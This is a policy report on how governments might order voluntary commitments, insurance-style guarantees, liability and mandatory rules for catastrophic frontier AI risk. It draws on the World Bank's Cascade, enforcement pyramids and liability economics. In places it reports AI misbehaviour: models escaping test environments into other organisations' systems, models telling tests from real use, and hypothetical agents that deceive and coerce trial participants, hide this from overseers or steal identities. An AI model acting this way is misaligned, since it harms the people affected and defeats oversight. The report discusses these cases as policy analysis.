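# In What Order Should Governments Use Voluntary Commitments, Insurance-Style Guarantees and Mandatory Rules for Frontier AI Risk?

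## What are the measures, and what does it mean to order them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write text, produce working software and answer questions in biology or law, whereas older systems did a single job such as filtering spam. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as frontier models in March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken both. Lawmakers need a definition that lasts longer. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), a safety law for frontier developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Few companies can afford that much computing. *International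 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

This report is about rare and very large risks, unlike those from biased hiring software or a chatbot's wrong answers. Under California's law, a risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The law covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

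There is some evidence for each. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Since then, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Nobody permanently lost control in these cases, but they make the concern more concrete.

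A developer has some incentive of its own to avoid such events, but probably not enough. Much of the harm would fall on people who neither built nor bought the model, so it is not reflected in the product's price. Economists call such harm an externality. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not.

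### The families of measures

A **market-based measure** changes the cost of unsafe conduct but lets the company choose its precautions. Liability does this through damages, a tax through a charge on the risky activity, and disclosure through the reactions of customers and investors. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the value of an AI project to an investor as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. Harm to outsiders affects this value only if the company is made to pay for it. Once a court can award damages, the expected return falls and the spread widens, so a precaution that seemed only to add costs may pay for itself.

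Governments can also use their own purchasing to influence how firms behave. In 2024 the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out a plan to develop a minimum good-practice standard for firms that sell AI products and services, and to consult on making it a condition of public-sector contracts. Under such a condition, a firm that did not meet the standard could still sell to other customers, but not to the public sector.

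A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise by a company about its safety conduct that no law requires it to make or keep. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's new official term for AI). Under the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor and a board committee that oversees all of these. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty and covers only those who signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive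 and Amazon's founder among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

**Insurance and guarantees** determine who pays after a loss. An insurer collects premiums from many companies and pays the claims of the few that suffer losses. A guarantee is a promise by a third party, often the state, to pay losses above a set amount. A backstop is a state guarantee for losses beyond what companies and private insurers can pay. Tomei and colleagues count insurance among the market mechanisms because an insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. This report treats insurance as a separate family because, unlike a tax or a damages award, it takes part of the loss away from the company that caused it. Tomei and colleagues also raise the example of a catastrophe bond for society-wide AI incidents, in which investors put up money in advance and forfeit it to the insurer if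 a defined disaster happens.

The persistent problem with insurance-style guarantees is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. If the state promises to cover a developer's worst losses, the developer still collects all the profit from an early release, while taxpayers carry some of the risk. Private insurers limit this problem with deductibles, inspections and premiums that rise after bad conduct. A state guarantee includes these only if the government writes them in.

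Insurance also depends on how losses are distributed. Motor insurers can set a price because they see thousands of modest accidents a year, and no single crash changes the annual total much. Pricing is harder when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme losses are large enough to dominate the average. Twenty years without an extreme loss are then a poor guide to the expected cost, because one event the following year can exceed all the earlier losses combined. In AI, the obvious candidate for such a loss is an engineered pathogen that spreads from person to person.

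A **mandate** is a legal duty backed by penalties, such as compulsory testing, audits, insurance or approval before release. California's law, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Mandates can also support other kinds of measures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory insurance for frontier developers, on the ground that competitors fail to coordinate and so voluntarily buy too little cover.

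**Public funding** pays for safety work directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests frontier models before and after release and does its own safety research. It has no regulatory powers, and in its early days it relied on companies' promises to give it access to their models.

### Three meanings of "order"

Governments rarely use one family of measures alone, and some combinations work badly. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017), a chapter on environmental policy, gives the example of a carbon tax combined with a law that prescribes particular energy-saving equipment. The tax is meant to let each firm find its cheapest way to cut emissions, but the equipment law takes that choice away, so the tax does little except raise revenue. One remedy the chapter suggests is to start with the less interventionist measures and keep others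 in reserve.

That is an ordering rule. It sets which kind of measure to try first and what must happen before moving to the next. A well-known example from development finance is the World Bank's Cascade, which puts private money ahead of public money. But people who agree on "lightest first" can mean quite different things by it.

An order of measures may mean a sequence in time, in which the government tries measure A and moves to measure B if A fails. This requires a trigger to bring B into force, and the trigger must be an observable event or threshold fixed in advance. The order may instead be one of preference, in which the government uses B only if it judges that A cannot work. Officials can make that judgement before anyone has tried A. Or the order may mean layering, where A, B and C apply at once, each to a different size of loss.

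Alder, an invented developer, has $10 billion in assets and a new model ready for release. The model might corrupt a customer's records, at a cost of a few million dollars. A criminal gang might use it for a cyberattack that does $3 billion of damage. Alder's tests also cannot rule out that it would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

If the government introduces the measures one after another, Alder signs a pledge to test its models and then releases this one. The government has announced that compulsory testing will begin if an auditor finds that Alder skipped a promised test, or if an incident causes more than $100 million of damage. Until either happens, the pledge is the only new measure for all three risks, including the pathogen.

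Under an order of preference, officials assess each risk before the release. Liability seems sufficient for corrupted records, because the customer knows whom to sue and Alder can pay. Damages from the pathogen, however, could exceed everything Alder owns. Alder would then be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay all the damages it owed, so liability would deter it too little. A pledge from Alder would not bind its rivals. The officials therefore require a test before release, although no lighter measure has yet failed. They may well disagree about the cyberattack, because Alder could pay but a court might struggle to trace the damage to its model.

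Layering divides the cost of a loss among several payers according to its size. Suppose Alder pays the first $500 million of any loss, private insurers pay the next $1.5 billion, and the state pays the rest. The $3 billion cyberattack would then cost the state $1 billion. Compensation cannot reverse an epidemic, so a testing duty also applies from the first day. An incident determines who pays but does not bring any new measure into force.

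A minister could call a policy "markets first" whether, on the day of release, Alder was subject to only a promise, a compulsory pathogen test plus ordinary liability, or a testing duty together with an insurance policy and a state guarantee.

Policy documents also blur these meanings. The UK government wrote in 2024 that it would consider binding measures if existing ones "were no longer adequate", which sounds like an order in time. In the same paragraph, it said it would legislate only if it lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. That condition rests on a forecast, so it could be met before anything has gone wrong. The government still listed the threshold for intervention as an open question.

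### What a lightest-first rule takes for granted

Any lightest-first rule depends on four assumptions: failure is visible, failure is survivable, the next measure can be ready in time, and the early measure does not obstruct the later one. These assumptions matter most for an order in time, but an order of preference also depends on them, because officials who wrongly judge a light measure sufficient need a chance to discover and correct the mistake.

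Visibility is a problem because developers hold most of the evidence. They know what went wrong in training and how a model did on internal tests, and outsiders often do not. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release. A company may also keep a promise only superficially. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the researcher Schuett's argument that developers have a strong incentive to do this because pausing development is so expensive.

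Even when a failure is visible to everyone, regulators can apply what they learn only if they get a second attempt. Gunningham and Sinclair favour gradual escalation, but they rule it out where there is a serious risk of "imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage". They also accept a tougher first step where the regulator has only one chance to influence the conduct. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, comes close to such a case because nobody can recall them afterwards. However, the word "imminent" is open to interpretation, so someone who thinks catastrophic misuse is a decade away can accept the exception and still want to start with pledges.

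Timing looks difficult because the best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Gunningham and Sinclair's nuclear example suggests that a workable sequence needs a regulator with enforcement powers already in place. After a near meltdown at an American plant, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself. Some operators ignored it, and after five years of frustration the institute turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The threat worked because the commission already had the power to shut a plant down. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw a different lesson from slow government. They reason that if states alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, large purchasers, investors and insurers should build safety criteria into their decisions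 under existing law.

The fourth assumption has evidence on both sides. The analyst Karnofsky argued that companies' "if-then" commitments, which require a given safeguard if a model has a given dangerous capability, could serve as prototypes for regulation. To some extent they have, since company frameworks have informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. But commitments can also weaken before legislatures copy them into law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that rivals can undercut a company's safety spending, which puts steady pressure on its commitments. Bommasani and colleagues warn more generally that early governance choices create lasting path dependencies, as they did for the internet. This matters because much of global AI policy already consists of voluntary action by large companies, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments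 to the White House?* (2025) observes. Guarantees could also obstruct later measures, because developers and insurers that have built their business on a state promise to pay would have strong reason to fight its withdrawal.

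## Where does the rule of markets first and public action last come from?

The rule arose separately among development banks, which wanted to save public money, and among scholars of regulatory enforcement, who wanted companies to cooperate without a court case every time. Applying either version to frontier AI is an analogy, and how well it works depends on the reasons behind that version.

### The World Bank's Cascade

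The World Bank lends to developing countries and advises their governments. In 2015 the members of the United Nations agreed on development goals, and the development banks soon realised that official money would not pay for them. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, spoke of using billions in aid to draw in trillions in investment. The Bank adopted the Cascade on 28 March 2017, according to its own historical timeline.

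The World Bank preferred private finance before it had a name for the approach. Cordella noted in *Optimizing Finance for Development* (2018) that the Bank's founding articles already required it to promote private investment through guarantees, and to supply its own funds where private capital was not available on reasonable terms.

Suppose a government wants a new power station. Bank staff first ask whether private investors would pay for it on commercial terms, without adding to public debt or to contingent liabilities (bills the state must pay only if something goes wrong). If so, the Bank promotes that solution. If not, staff look for the obstacle. It may be a policy, such as a price cap that keeps electricity below cost, and then the Bank supports a reform. Or it may be a risk, such as a state utility that might not pay its bills, and then the Bank offers a guarantee or takes a share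 of the risk. Public money funds the station only if reform and risk-sharing cannot bring investors in.

The rule puts markets first because public resources are scarce. *The World Bank Group's Approach to the Mobilization of Private Capital*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, describes the Cascade as a way to get the most from limited public resources. A guarantee fits awkwardly into that reasoning because it is a contingent liability, which may cost the government little at signing and a great deal later.

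The Bank's questions set out an order of preference. Staff can answer all of them before trying any option, so nobody has to wait for a reform to fail before offering a guarantee. But Cordella, an economist at the Bank, read the Cascade as an instruction to try reforms first, so he modelled it as a sequence in which one agency acts after another.

### What Cordella's model shows

In the model, every project needs one unit of capital, which costs c to fund whether a company or a government borrows it. A government that runs the project earns 1 from it. A company earns 1 + x, where x measures how much more efficient it is. In both cases outsiders gain y without paying for it. This benefit is also an externality, like the shorter journeys a new road may give people who never pay its owner.

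A company invests only if 1 + x is at least c. Society gains whenever 1 + x + y is more than c. Projects that pass the second test but fail the first make up the investment gap that the Cascade is meant to fill. The government can fill it in three ways, each with a cost.

A reform lets the company collect a share e of the benefit to outsiders, for instance by charging a toll. The rest is lost because the toll keeps some drivers off the road. The net gain to society is 1 + x + ey − c.

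The subsidy is c − 1 − x, just enough to make the company invest. Cordella treats subsidised guarantees the same way. The payment itself is a transfer from taxpayers to the company, but funding each unit of it has a net cost to society of c − 1. The net gain is therefore 1 + x + y − c − (c − 1)(c − 1 − x).

Public funding gives up the company's extra efficiency, so the net gain is 1 + y − c.

Suppose that c = 1.5 and e = 0.8, and that there are three possible projects, a port, a road and a clinic. No company would build any of them without help, because the port and the road would each earn 1.4 and the clinic 1.05, all less than c. The table shows the net gain to society from each measure.

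| Project | x | y | Reform | Subsidy | Public funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 0.40 | 0.20 | **0.06** | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Road | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.54 | **0.65** | 0.30 |
| Clinic | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.13 | **0.30** |

The port does best with a reform, because a toll there would waste little outside benefit. The road does best with a subsidy, because a toll would waste more and the road is close enough to profitable that a small payment is enough. A company has almost no advantage in running the clinic, so the government may as well pay for it directly.

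If the government can choose the right measure for each project, it gains 0.06 + 0.65 + 0.30 = 1.01, and the order in which it acts makes no difference. Cordella calls this point trivial but often forgotten.

Usually the government cannot be this precise. A reform applies to every project that still lacks funding, and a subsidy has a single rate. If the government follows the Cascade and starts with the reform, all three projects become profitable and go ahead, so the other measures go unused and the total gain is 0.79. If it starts with a subsidy of 0.1, the port and the road go ahead but the clinic does not. The government then builds the clinic with public funding, and the total gain is 1.00.

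The Cascade does worse here because the agency in charge of reform behaves as if nobody will act after it. Cordella calls such agencies myopic. A forward-looking agency would see that there are better options for the road and the clinic and would hold the reform back.

Myopic agencies can still do well with the Cascade if reforms waste little. With e = 0.95, reform first yields 1.06 in this example, compared with 1.01 for subsidy first. A reform that wastes nothing, such as cutting red tape or corruption, can close the whole gap by itself, and the Cascade is then plainly right.

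Cordella proves that, for forward-looking agencies, the Cascade is never the best order if the best mix includes any reforms. The proof depends on the model's full range of projects, which always includes some that are only just unprofitable. Some subsidy should come first because a tiny one makes those projects profitable at almost no cost, whereas a reform would waste part of their benefit to outsiders.

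Cordella does not recommend "subsidies first" as a universal rule. He accepts that government failures, which he leaves out, could change the answer. Reforms that affect every project, such as weaker environmental standards, could also change it. With such reforms, the order no longer matters for forward-looking agencies, and the Cascade is more often the best order for myopic ones.

### Is public money really the constraint?

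*The World Bank's Preference for Private Finance* (2018), a reply from the think tank Center for Global Development, objects that the model has no government budget constraint, even though scarce public money is the whole reason for the Cascade. If public funds become more expensive as the government uses more of them, private finance is the better choice for more projects, and reforms become more important.

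Cordella anticipated this. He asserts, without working it through, that a fixed budget would change how much the government can subsidise or build, but not the best order. The example above is consistent with his claim. Suppose the government has only 0.3 to spend, exactly enough to fund a subsidy of 0.1 for both the port and the road. The clinic then has to rely on the reform, and the total is 0.89, still better than the Cascade's 0.79. Only a government with almost nothing to spend would have to settle for reform alone.

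The Center for Global Development also doubts that scarcity justifies the rule. If passengers can pay fees high enough for a private airport to make a profit, they can pay the same fees to a public one, and the government should be able to borrow against that income. Governments sometimes cannot borrow even for profitable projects, and the Center accepts the Cascade as a possible second-best solution in those cases. Otherwise it would choose between public and private finance by comparing their efficiency. It cites a proposed expressway from Nairobi to Mombasa, for which the contractor Bechtel estimated financing costs of $15 billion under a public-private partnership and $3 billion under ordinary public procurement. Bechtel was lobbying for the public option, and such comparisons can hide who pays for cost overruns, so the figures are weak evidence, but they show why a flow chart that always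 leads to private finance is poor advice.

Campaign groups have been harsher. *Development to the rescue of finance* (2017), by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the Bank, quotes critics who warn that each guarantee limits what a government can later invest itself, and that the Cascade includes no test of whether private finance would serve the public interest. The group's *Civil society calls for World Bank to reroute 'Evolution Roadmap'* (2023) reports the complaint that the approach had failed to deliver the promised trillions, even as the Bank proposed to expand it. That shortfall is serious evidence against the Cascade as a way to raise money, but it does not prove that starting with public funds would have built more.

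### The enforcement pyramid

The regulatory version of the rule is instead meant to guide when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed a pyramid of responses. An inspector who finds a breach at a nursing home starts at the bottom, with persuasion. If that fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the home's licence and finally its loss. Most cases should end near the bottom, and a home that starts to cooperate moves back down.

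A second pyramid applies to whole industries and is the closer parallel for AI policy. At the base, an industry regulates itself. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and the state can punish violations. California's safety-framework requirement looks much like this. The top two levels are command regulation, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment.

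Part of the argument for starting with mild enforcement is that inspectors who punish at every opportunity will, as Ayres and Braithwaite remark, spend more time in court than in mines. They also argue that most managers obey the law most of the time because it is the law, but start to look for loopholes once an inspector treats them as cheats. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite watched coal-mine safety directors take inspectors aside and ask them to insist on repairs that head office had refused to fund.

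Persuasion alone would fail with a company that cares only about profit. The book covers that case with a model by the political scientist John Scholz, who treated regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both sides do well if they cooperate, but each can gain in a single round by cheating. Scholz's regulator plays tit for tat. It cooperates until the company cheats, punishes at once, and forgives as soon as the company complies again. A company that expects many more rounds then earns more by complying.

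The steps in between make the threat believable. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. Sanctions that start small and grow also keep companies from gaining by delay, because the sanctions get harsher the longer a company draws out negotiations.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that self-regulation at the base of the enforcement pyramid is less likely without severe sanctions at the top. In earlier research on 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and colleagues had identified a group of "benign big guns", regulators that hardly ever used their enormous powers. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks. The researchers acknowledge that their data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. Gunningham's (2015) review of enforcement strategies, *Compliance, Enforcement, and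 Regulatory Excellence*, finds qualified support for the approach and notes that tit for tat changes companies' behaviour more than their attitudes.

"Lightest first" therefore means different things in the pyramid and in the Cascade. A government can leave public money out of a power station until attempts to raise private finance have failed, but a regulator that starts with persuasion needs its strongest powers already in law, as the American nuclear industry showed. A legislature that waits for voluntary commitments to fail before it passes any binding rules is following the Cascade, even if it describes its approach in the pyramid's terms.

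### Official guidance, and when not to escalate

Governments have adopted a milder form of the idea. In the United States, President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 told agencies to identify and assess alternatives to direct regulation, including user fees, marketable permits and information for the public. An agency can do this on paper and does not have to try a permit scheme and have it fail before writing a rule.

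Canada and the European Union later adopted the phrase "smart regulation" from a 1998 book by Gunningham, Grabosky and Sinclair. Gunningham and Sinclair complain that policymakers took the parts that suited them and were reluctant to move up the pyramid from voluntary measures to enforcement for fear of offending business. Their example of a bad outcome is an Australian climate policy that had voluntary measures but no enforcement.

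They also describe a better use of voluntary action. In the 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked firms to cut their toxic releases further than the law required. Firms that ignored the request still had to meet the existing legal limits, so they could not simply free-ride on those that volunteered.

Gunningham and Sinclair's exception for imminent irreversible or catastrophic harm applies even where the regulator is able to escalate. They object to the waiting itself, so a quicker or better-staffed regulator would not solve the problem.

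Ayres and Braithwaite's exception for one-off encounters follows from the game theory, since tit for tat works only when there is a next round. They concede that a profit-seeking company will cheat every time in such encounters. They add that the state can go straight to punishment only for the most serious offences. A catastrophic release would surely count as one. They also want regulators to be able to shut down the rare company that fines don't deter, because such companies can do the most damage.

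Gunningham warns that the main alternative, directing inspections to wherever measured risk is highest, works badly when a regulator can measure only routine failures and not rare events with huge consequences. He cites the 2008 financial crisis.

### Which reasons apply to AI?

The rule comes from scarcity, although for AI the main shortage is of people who can judge whether a model is safe, rather than of money. Developers know their own models better than the government does, which is a good reason to let them choose many of their precautions. But this reduces the government's need for experts less than it might seem. Gunningham finds that checking companies' own risk plans takes specialist, high-quality regulators and companies that want the plans to work. He also finds that the less a regulator knows about the companies it oversees, the less practical it is to move to stricter measures.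 A government short of experts therefore has reason to start with light measures and begin hiring at the same time.

*Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later summary of the theory, addresses a related weakness, which is that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. He proposes that regulators bring in a widening network of outside parties to add pressure. A small AI regulator facing some of the world's richest companies might similarly need to enlist insurers or large customers.

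Uncertainty also applies, but it can favour either less intervention or more. Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, so a detailed rule might lock in a poor one. This favours measures that leave the method open, but such measures can be mandatory as well as voluntary. For example, a law can require a developer to test for a dangerous capability without specifying the method. Uncertainty about how bad the harm could be, on the other hand, is a reason for more caution. A later section covers the separate question of the value of waiting for better information.

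Gunningham finds that responsive regulation suits large, easily identified companies that a regulator can visit repeatedly. This favours using the pyramid for frontier developers, which are few and conspicuous. For a late incident report or a badly documented test, persuasion followed by a fine seems sensible.

Cordella's warning about myopia also applies to frontier AI. In his model, an early measure can deal with cases that a later one would have handled better. A government that guaranteed developers' losses before settling its testing rules could make the same mistake, because developers covered by the guarantee might release models that a test would have held back.

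The Cascade is meant to get useful projects built when companies find them unprofitable, and that purpose does not carry over to frontier AI. Cordella sets aside projects that are already profitable because they need no help, but a frontier model will often be profitable. If c stays at 1.5 and x is 0.7, the developer makes a profit of 0.2. If the expected harm to outsiders is 0.4, then y is −0.4 and society loses 0.2. A subsidy or a cheap guarantee would only make the release more attractive. The useful reform is the reverse of Cordella's toll, because it makes the company bear y, as liability is meant to do. The Cascade suits safety research better, because much of the benefit of that research goes to people who do not pay for it.

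The consequences of failure also differ. If private finance for a power station falls through, people go without the electricity for a few more years, which can be a heavy loss, but the station can still be built at the next step. If a developer's promise fails and someone uses its model to start an epidemic, a stricter rule the following year can only help prevent another one.

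## Can liability and other price incentives come first?

Liability acts directly on the externality. Some liability already applies because people can sue under tort law, which determines when whoever causes an injury must pay for it. If the prospect of paying damages made developers careful enough, governments could keep other measures in reserve.

### How liability changes a developer's decision

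Suppose that Alder, the invented developer from the first section, is about to release a product that has a 10% chance of leaking the private records of people who have never dealt with Alder. A leak would cost those people $50 million. A $1 million test would cut the chance to 4%, reducing the expected harm from $5 million to $2 million. Alder gains nothing by paying for the test unless it is liable for the harm. If it is liable, the test saves it $3 million in expected damages, so Alder runs it.

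The economist Steven Shavell gives the general version in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A company that must pay for harm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise its expected cost, x + p(x)h, which is also the expected cost to society. Here p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm.

Courts apply liability in two main forms. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell shows that both lead to the right precautions if the court judges reasonable care correctly, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to release a product. Suppose Alder would earn $2.5 million from the release before paying for the test. Under negligence, it runs the test, owes nothing for any leak that still happens, and makes a profit of $1.5 million. The remaining expected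 harm is $2 million, which is more than the profit, so society loses from the release. Under strict liability, Alder expects to pay that $2 million itself, so it holds the product back.

Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating frontier AI development like those activities. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects a court in a negligence case to ask only whether the developer followed established safety practices. It would probably not ask whether anyone should have built such a system when so little is known about controlling it. Similarly, when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk.

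### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that the choice between liability after harm and regulation before it depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more than regulators about their own models and what a safeguard would cost, which mostly favours liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that rules are good at spreading established practices, but nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of capability. Strict liability rewards a company for finding a safeguard that no regulator has thought of. Developers have less of an advantage on biological and nuclear weapons, because governments hold secret information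 about who is trying to build them and what help those people still need.

Regulation is better suited than liability to the largest harms, because a developer would be unable to pay the damages. Developers may also escape being sued, which is another reason to favour regulation. A family that lost someone to an engineered disease would have to trace the disease to its maker, then show that a particular model gave help that the maker could not have found elsewhere. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts struggle to establish causation even when medical AI works under a doctor's supervision. Causation will be harder still to establish for models that run with little supervision in many fields at once, unless developers have kept thorough records.

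Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only after someone has suffered harm, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. Shavell considers this advantage significant when accidents are unlikely. It matters less for frontier AI, where a regulator would have only a few companies to inspect and the harm could run to billions of dollars.

The four conditions therefore favour liability for ordinary, traceable harm and regulation for catastrophes. They do not imply that liability should come first, because a government can judge all four before any accident and use both measures at once. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither is always better, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape paying. He concludes that using them together is generally best. American senators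 were drafting such a combination in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. For $3 billion, it could cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the precaution would be worth more to society than it costs.

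However, the developer can lose only the $100 billion it owns, even though the law makes it liable for the whole $1 trillion. Spending the $3 billion would reduce its expected damages only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, so it does not spend the money.

Under strict liability, the developer would need more than $600 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence, $300 billion would be enough if a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, because, as Shavell points out, a company that takes reasonable care escapes liability altogether. The developer in the example has too little under either rule.

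*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses the same fact to defend a legal cap on developers' liability, since their solvency already limits it in practice. This argument holds if the cap is about as high as the developer's assets. In this example, a $10 billion cap would cut the developer's saving from the precaution to $50 million.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that companies take less care when they could not pay for the damage they might cause.

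One of several remedies Shavell lists is a tax equal to the expected harm, which a company pays whether or not an accident happens. The developer would owe $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it. It can afford either bill, and spending $3 billion on the precaution would save it $5 billion in tax. But whoever sets the tax has to know that the chance of disaster is 1%. Weil thinks a carbon tax is practical because the harm from one more tonne of emissions is fairly clear, whereas the effect of a single decision at an AI company on the risk of catastrophe is not.

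Compulsory insurance could have the same effect as the tax if the premium matched the risk. It has to be compulsory because a company gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay anyway. A later section considers whether private insurers could cover such a loss.

Criminal penalties are another remedy, because the threat of prison can deter an executive whose company has too little to lose. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents both criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

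### Weil's case for liability at the centre

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst outcomes, and argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could compensate the victims. He still wants liability to be the main instrument of AI policy, with other measures filling the gaps. His plan combines strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a new use of punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss.

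Weil explains the punitive damages with a hypothetical case. A company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. It divides that amount among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives another $20 million. The company pays for the risk before a catastrophe happens, because afterward the company or the courts might no longer exist.

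An award of $2 billion equals the risk only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. Otherwise the award has to be larger, because the developer will often pay nothing. For example, the developer with $100 billion has a model whose expected catastrophic harm is $10 billion. If there is a 20% chance that the model will cause a smaller accident first, the award must be $50 billion for the developer to expect to pay $10 billion. The $3 billion precaution halves the risk and therefore the award, which saves the developer $5 billion in expectation, so the developer takes it.

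If the chance of a smaller accident is only 5%, the award must be $200 billion without the precaution and $100 billion with it. The developer would lose everything in either case, so the award gives it no reason to take the precaution. Weil acknowledges that his plan works badly if these warning shots are unlikely. The escapes from test environments in 2026 suggest that warning shots do happen. But a punitive award also requires a plaintiff with a loss, and some of the most informative incidents may do almost no damage.

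Weil also acknowledges, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. He would therefore base the award partly on how closely the accident is linked to that risk. A company could then lower its bill most by fixing faults that might also cause a disaster. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to settle a question on which AI researchers disagree.

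American courts would also have to change their practice. They normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the actual loss. In the clinical trial case, the punitive award is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks that state courts have the power to make this change and that legislatures could too.

One objection to punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen is that no jury can tell a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.02% chance. Weil replies that every safety policy rests on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. That is a fair answer to people who would rather rely on regulators, but it weakens his argument that liability works even when people disagree about the size of the risk. His argument holds for ordinary damages, because the court measures harm that has already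 happened. To set these punitive damages, a jury would have to estimate the very risk that people disagree about.

Causation is a harder problem, and a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design addresses part of it. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities. To hold the developer liable at present, the victims would have to prove that it failed to take some specific precaution. Under the bill, they would need to show only that the conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

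Liability cannot help when nobody can identify the model that caused the harm, or when the chain of causes is too long. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and this pushes an American rival into a careless release. No court would hold the first company liable for what the rival's model did, so Weil accepts that open release may need direct regulation.

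Lawsuits are also slow. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) warns that they take years and may end in fines too small to matter to these companies, so it proposes personal liability for executives. Weil answers that companies respond to the liability they expect, long before any verdict. He therefore wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, so even his plan starts with a statute.

Some proposals would reduce liability instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, as a reward for joining a private governance scheme. A novice who makes a pathogen with a model's help is misusing it, so the protection would cover one of the most serious risks. The scheme would then improve safety only if its standards required more care than developers would have taken under liability.

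### Prices, limits and compute permits

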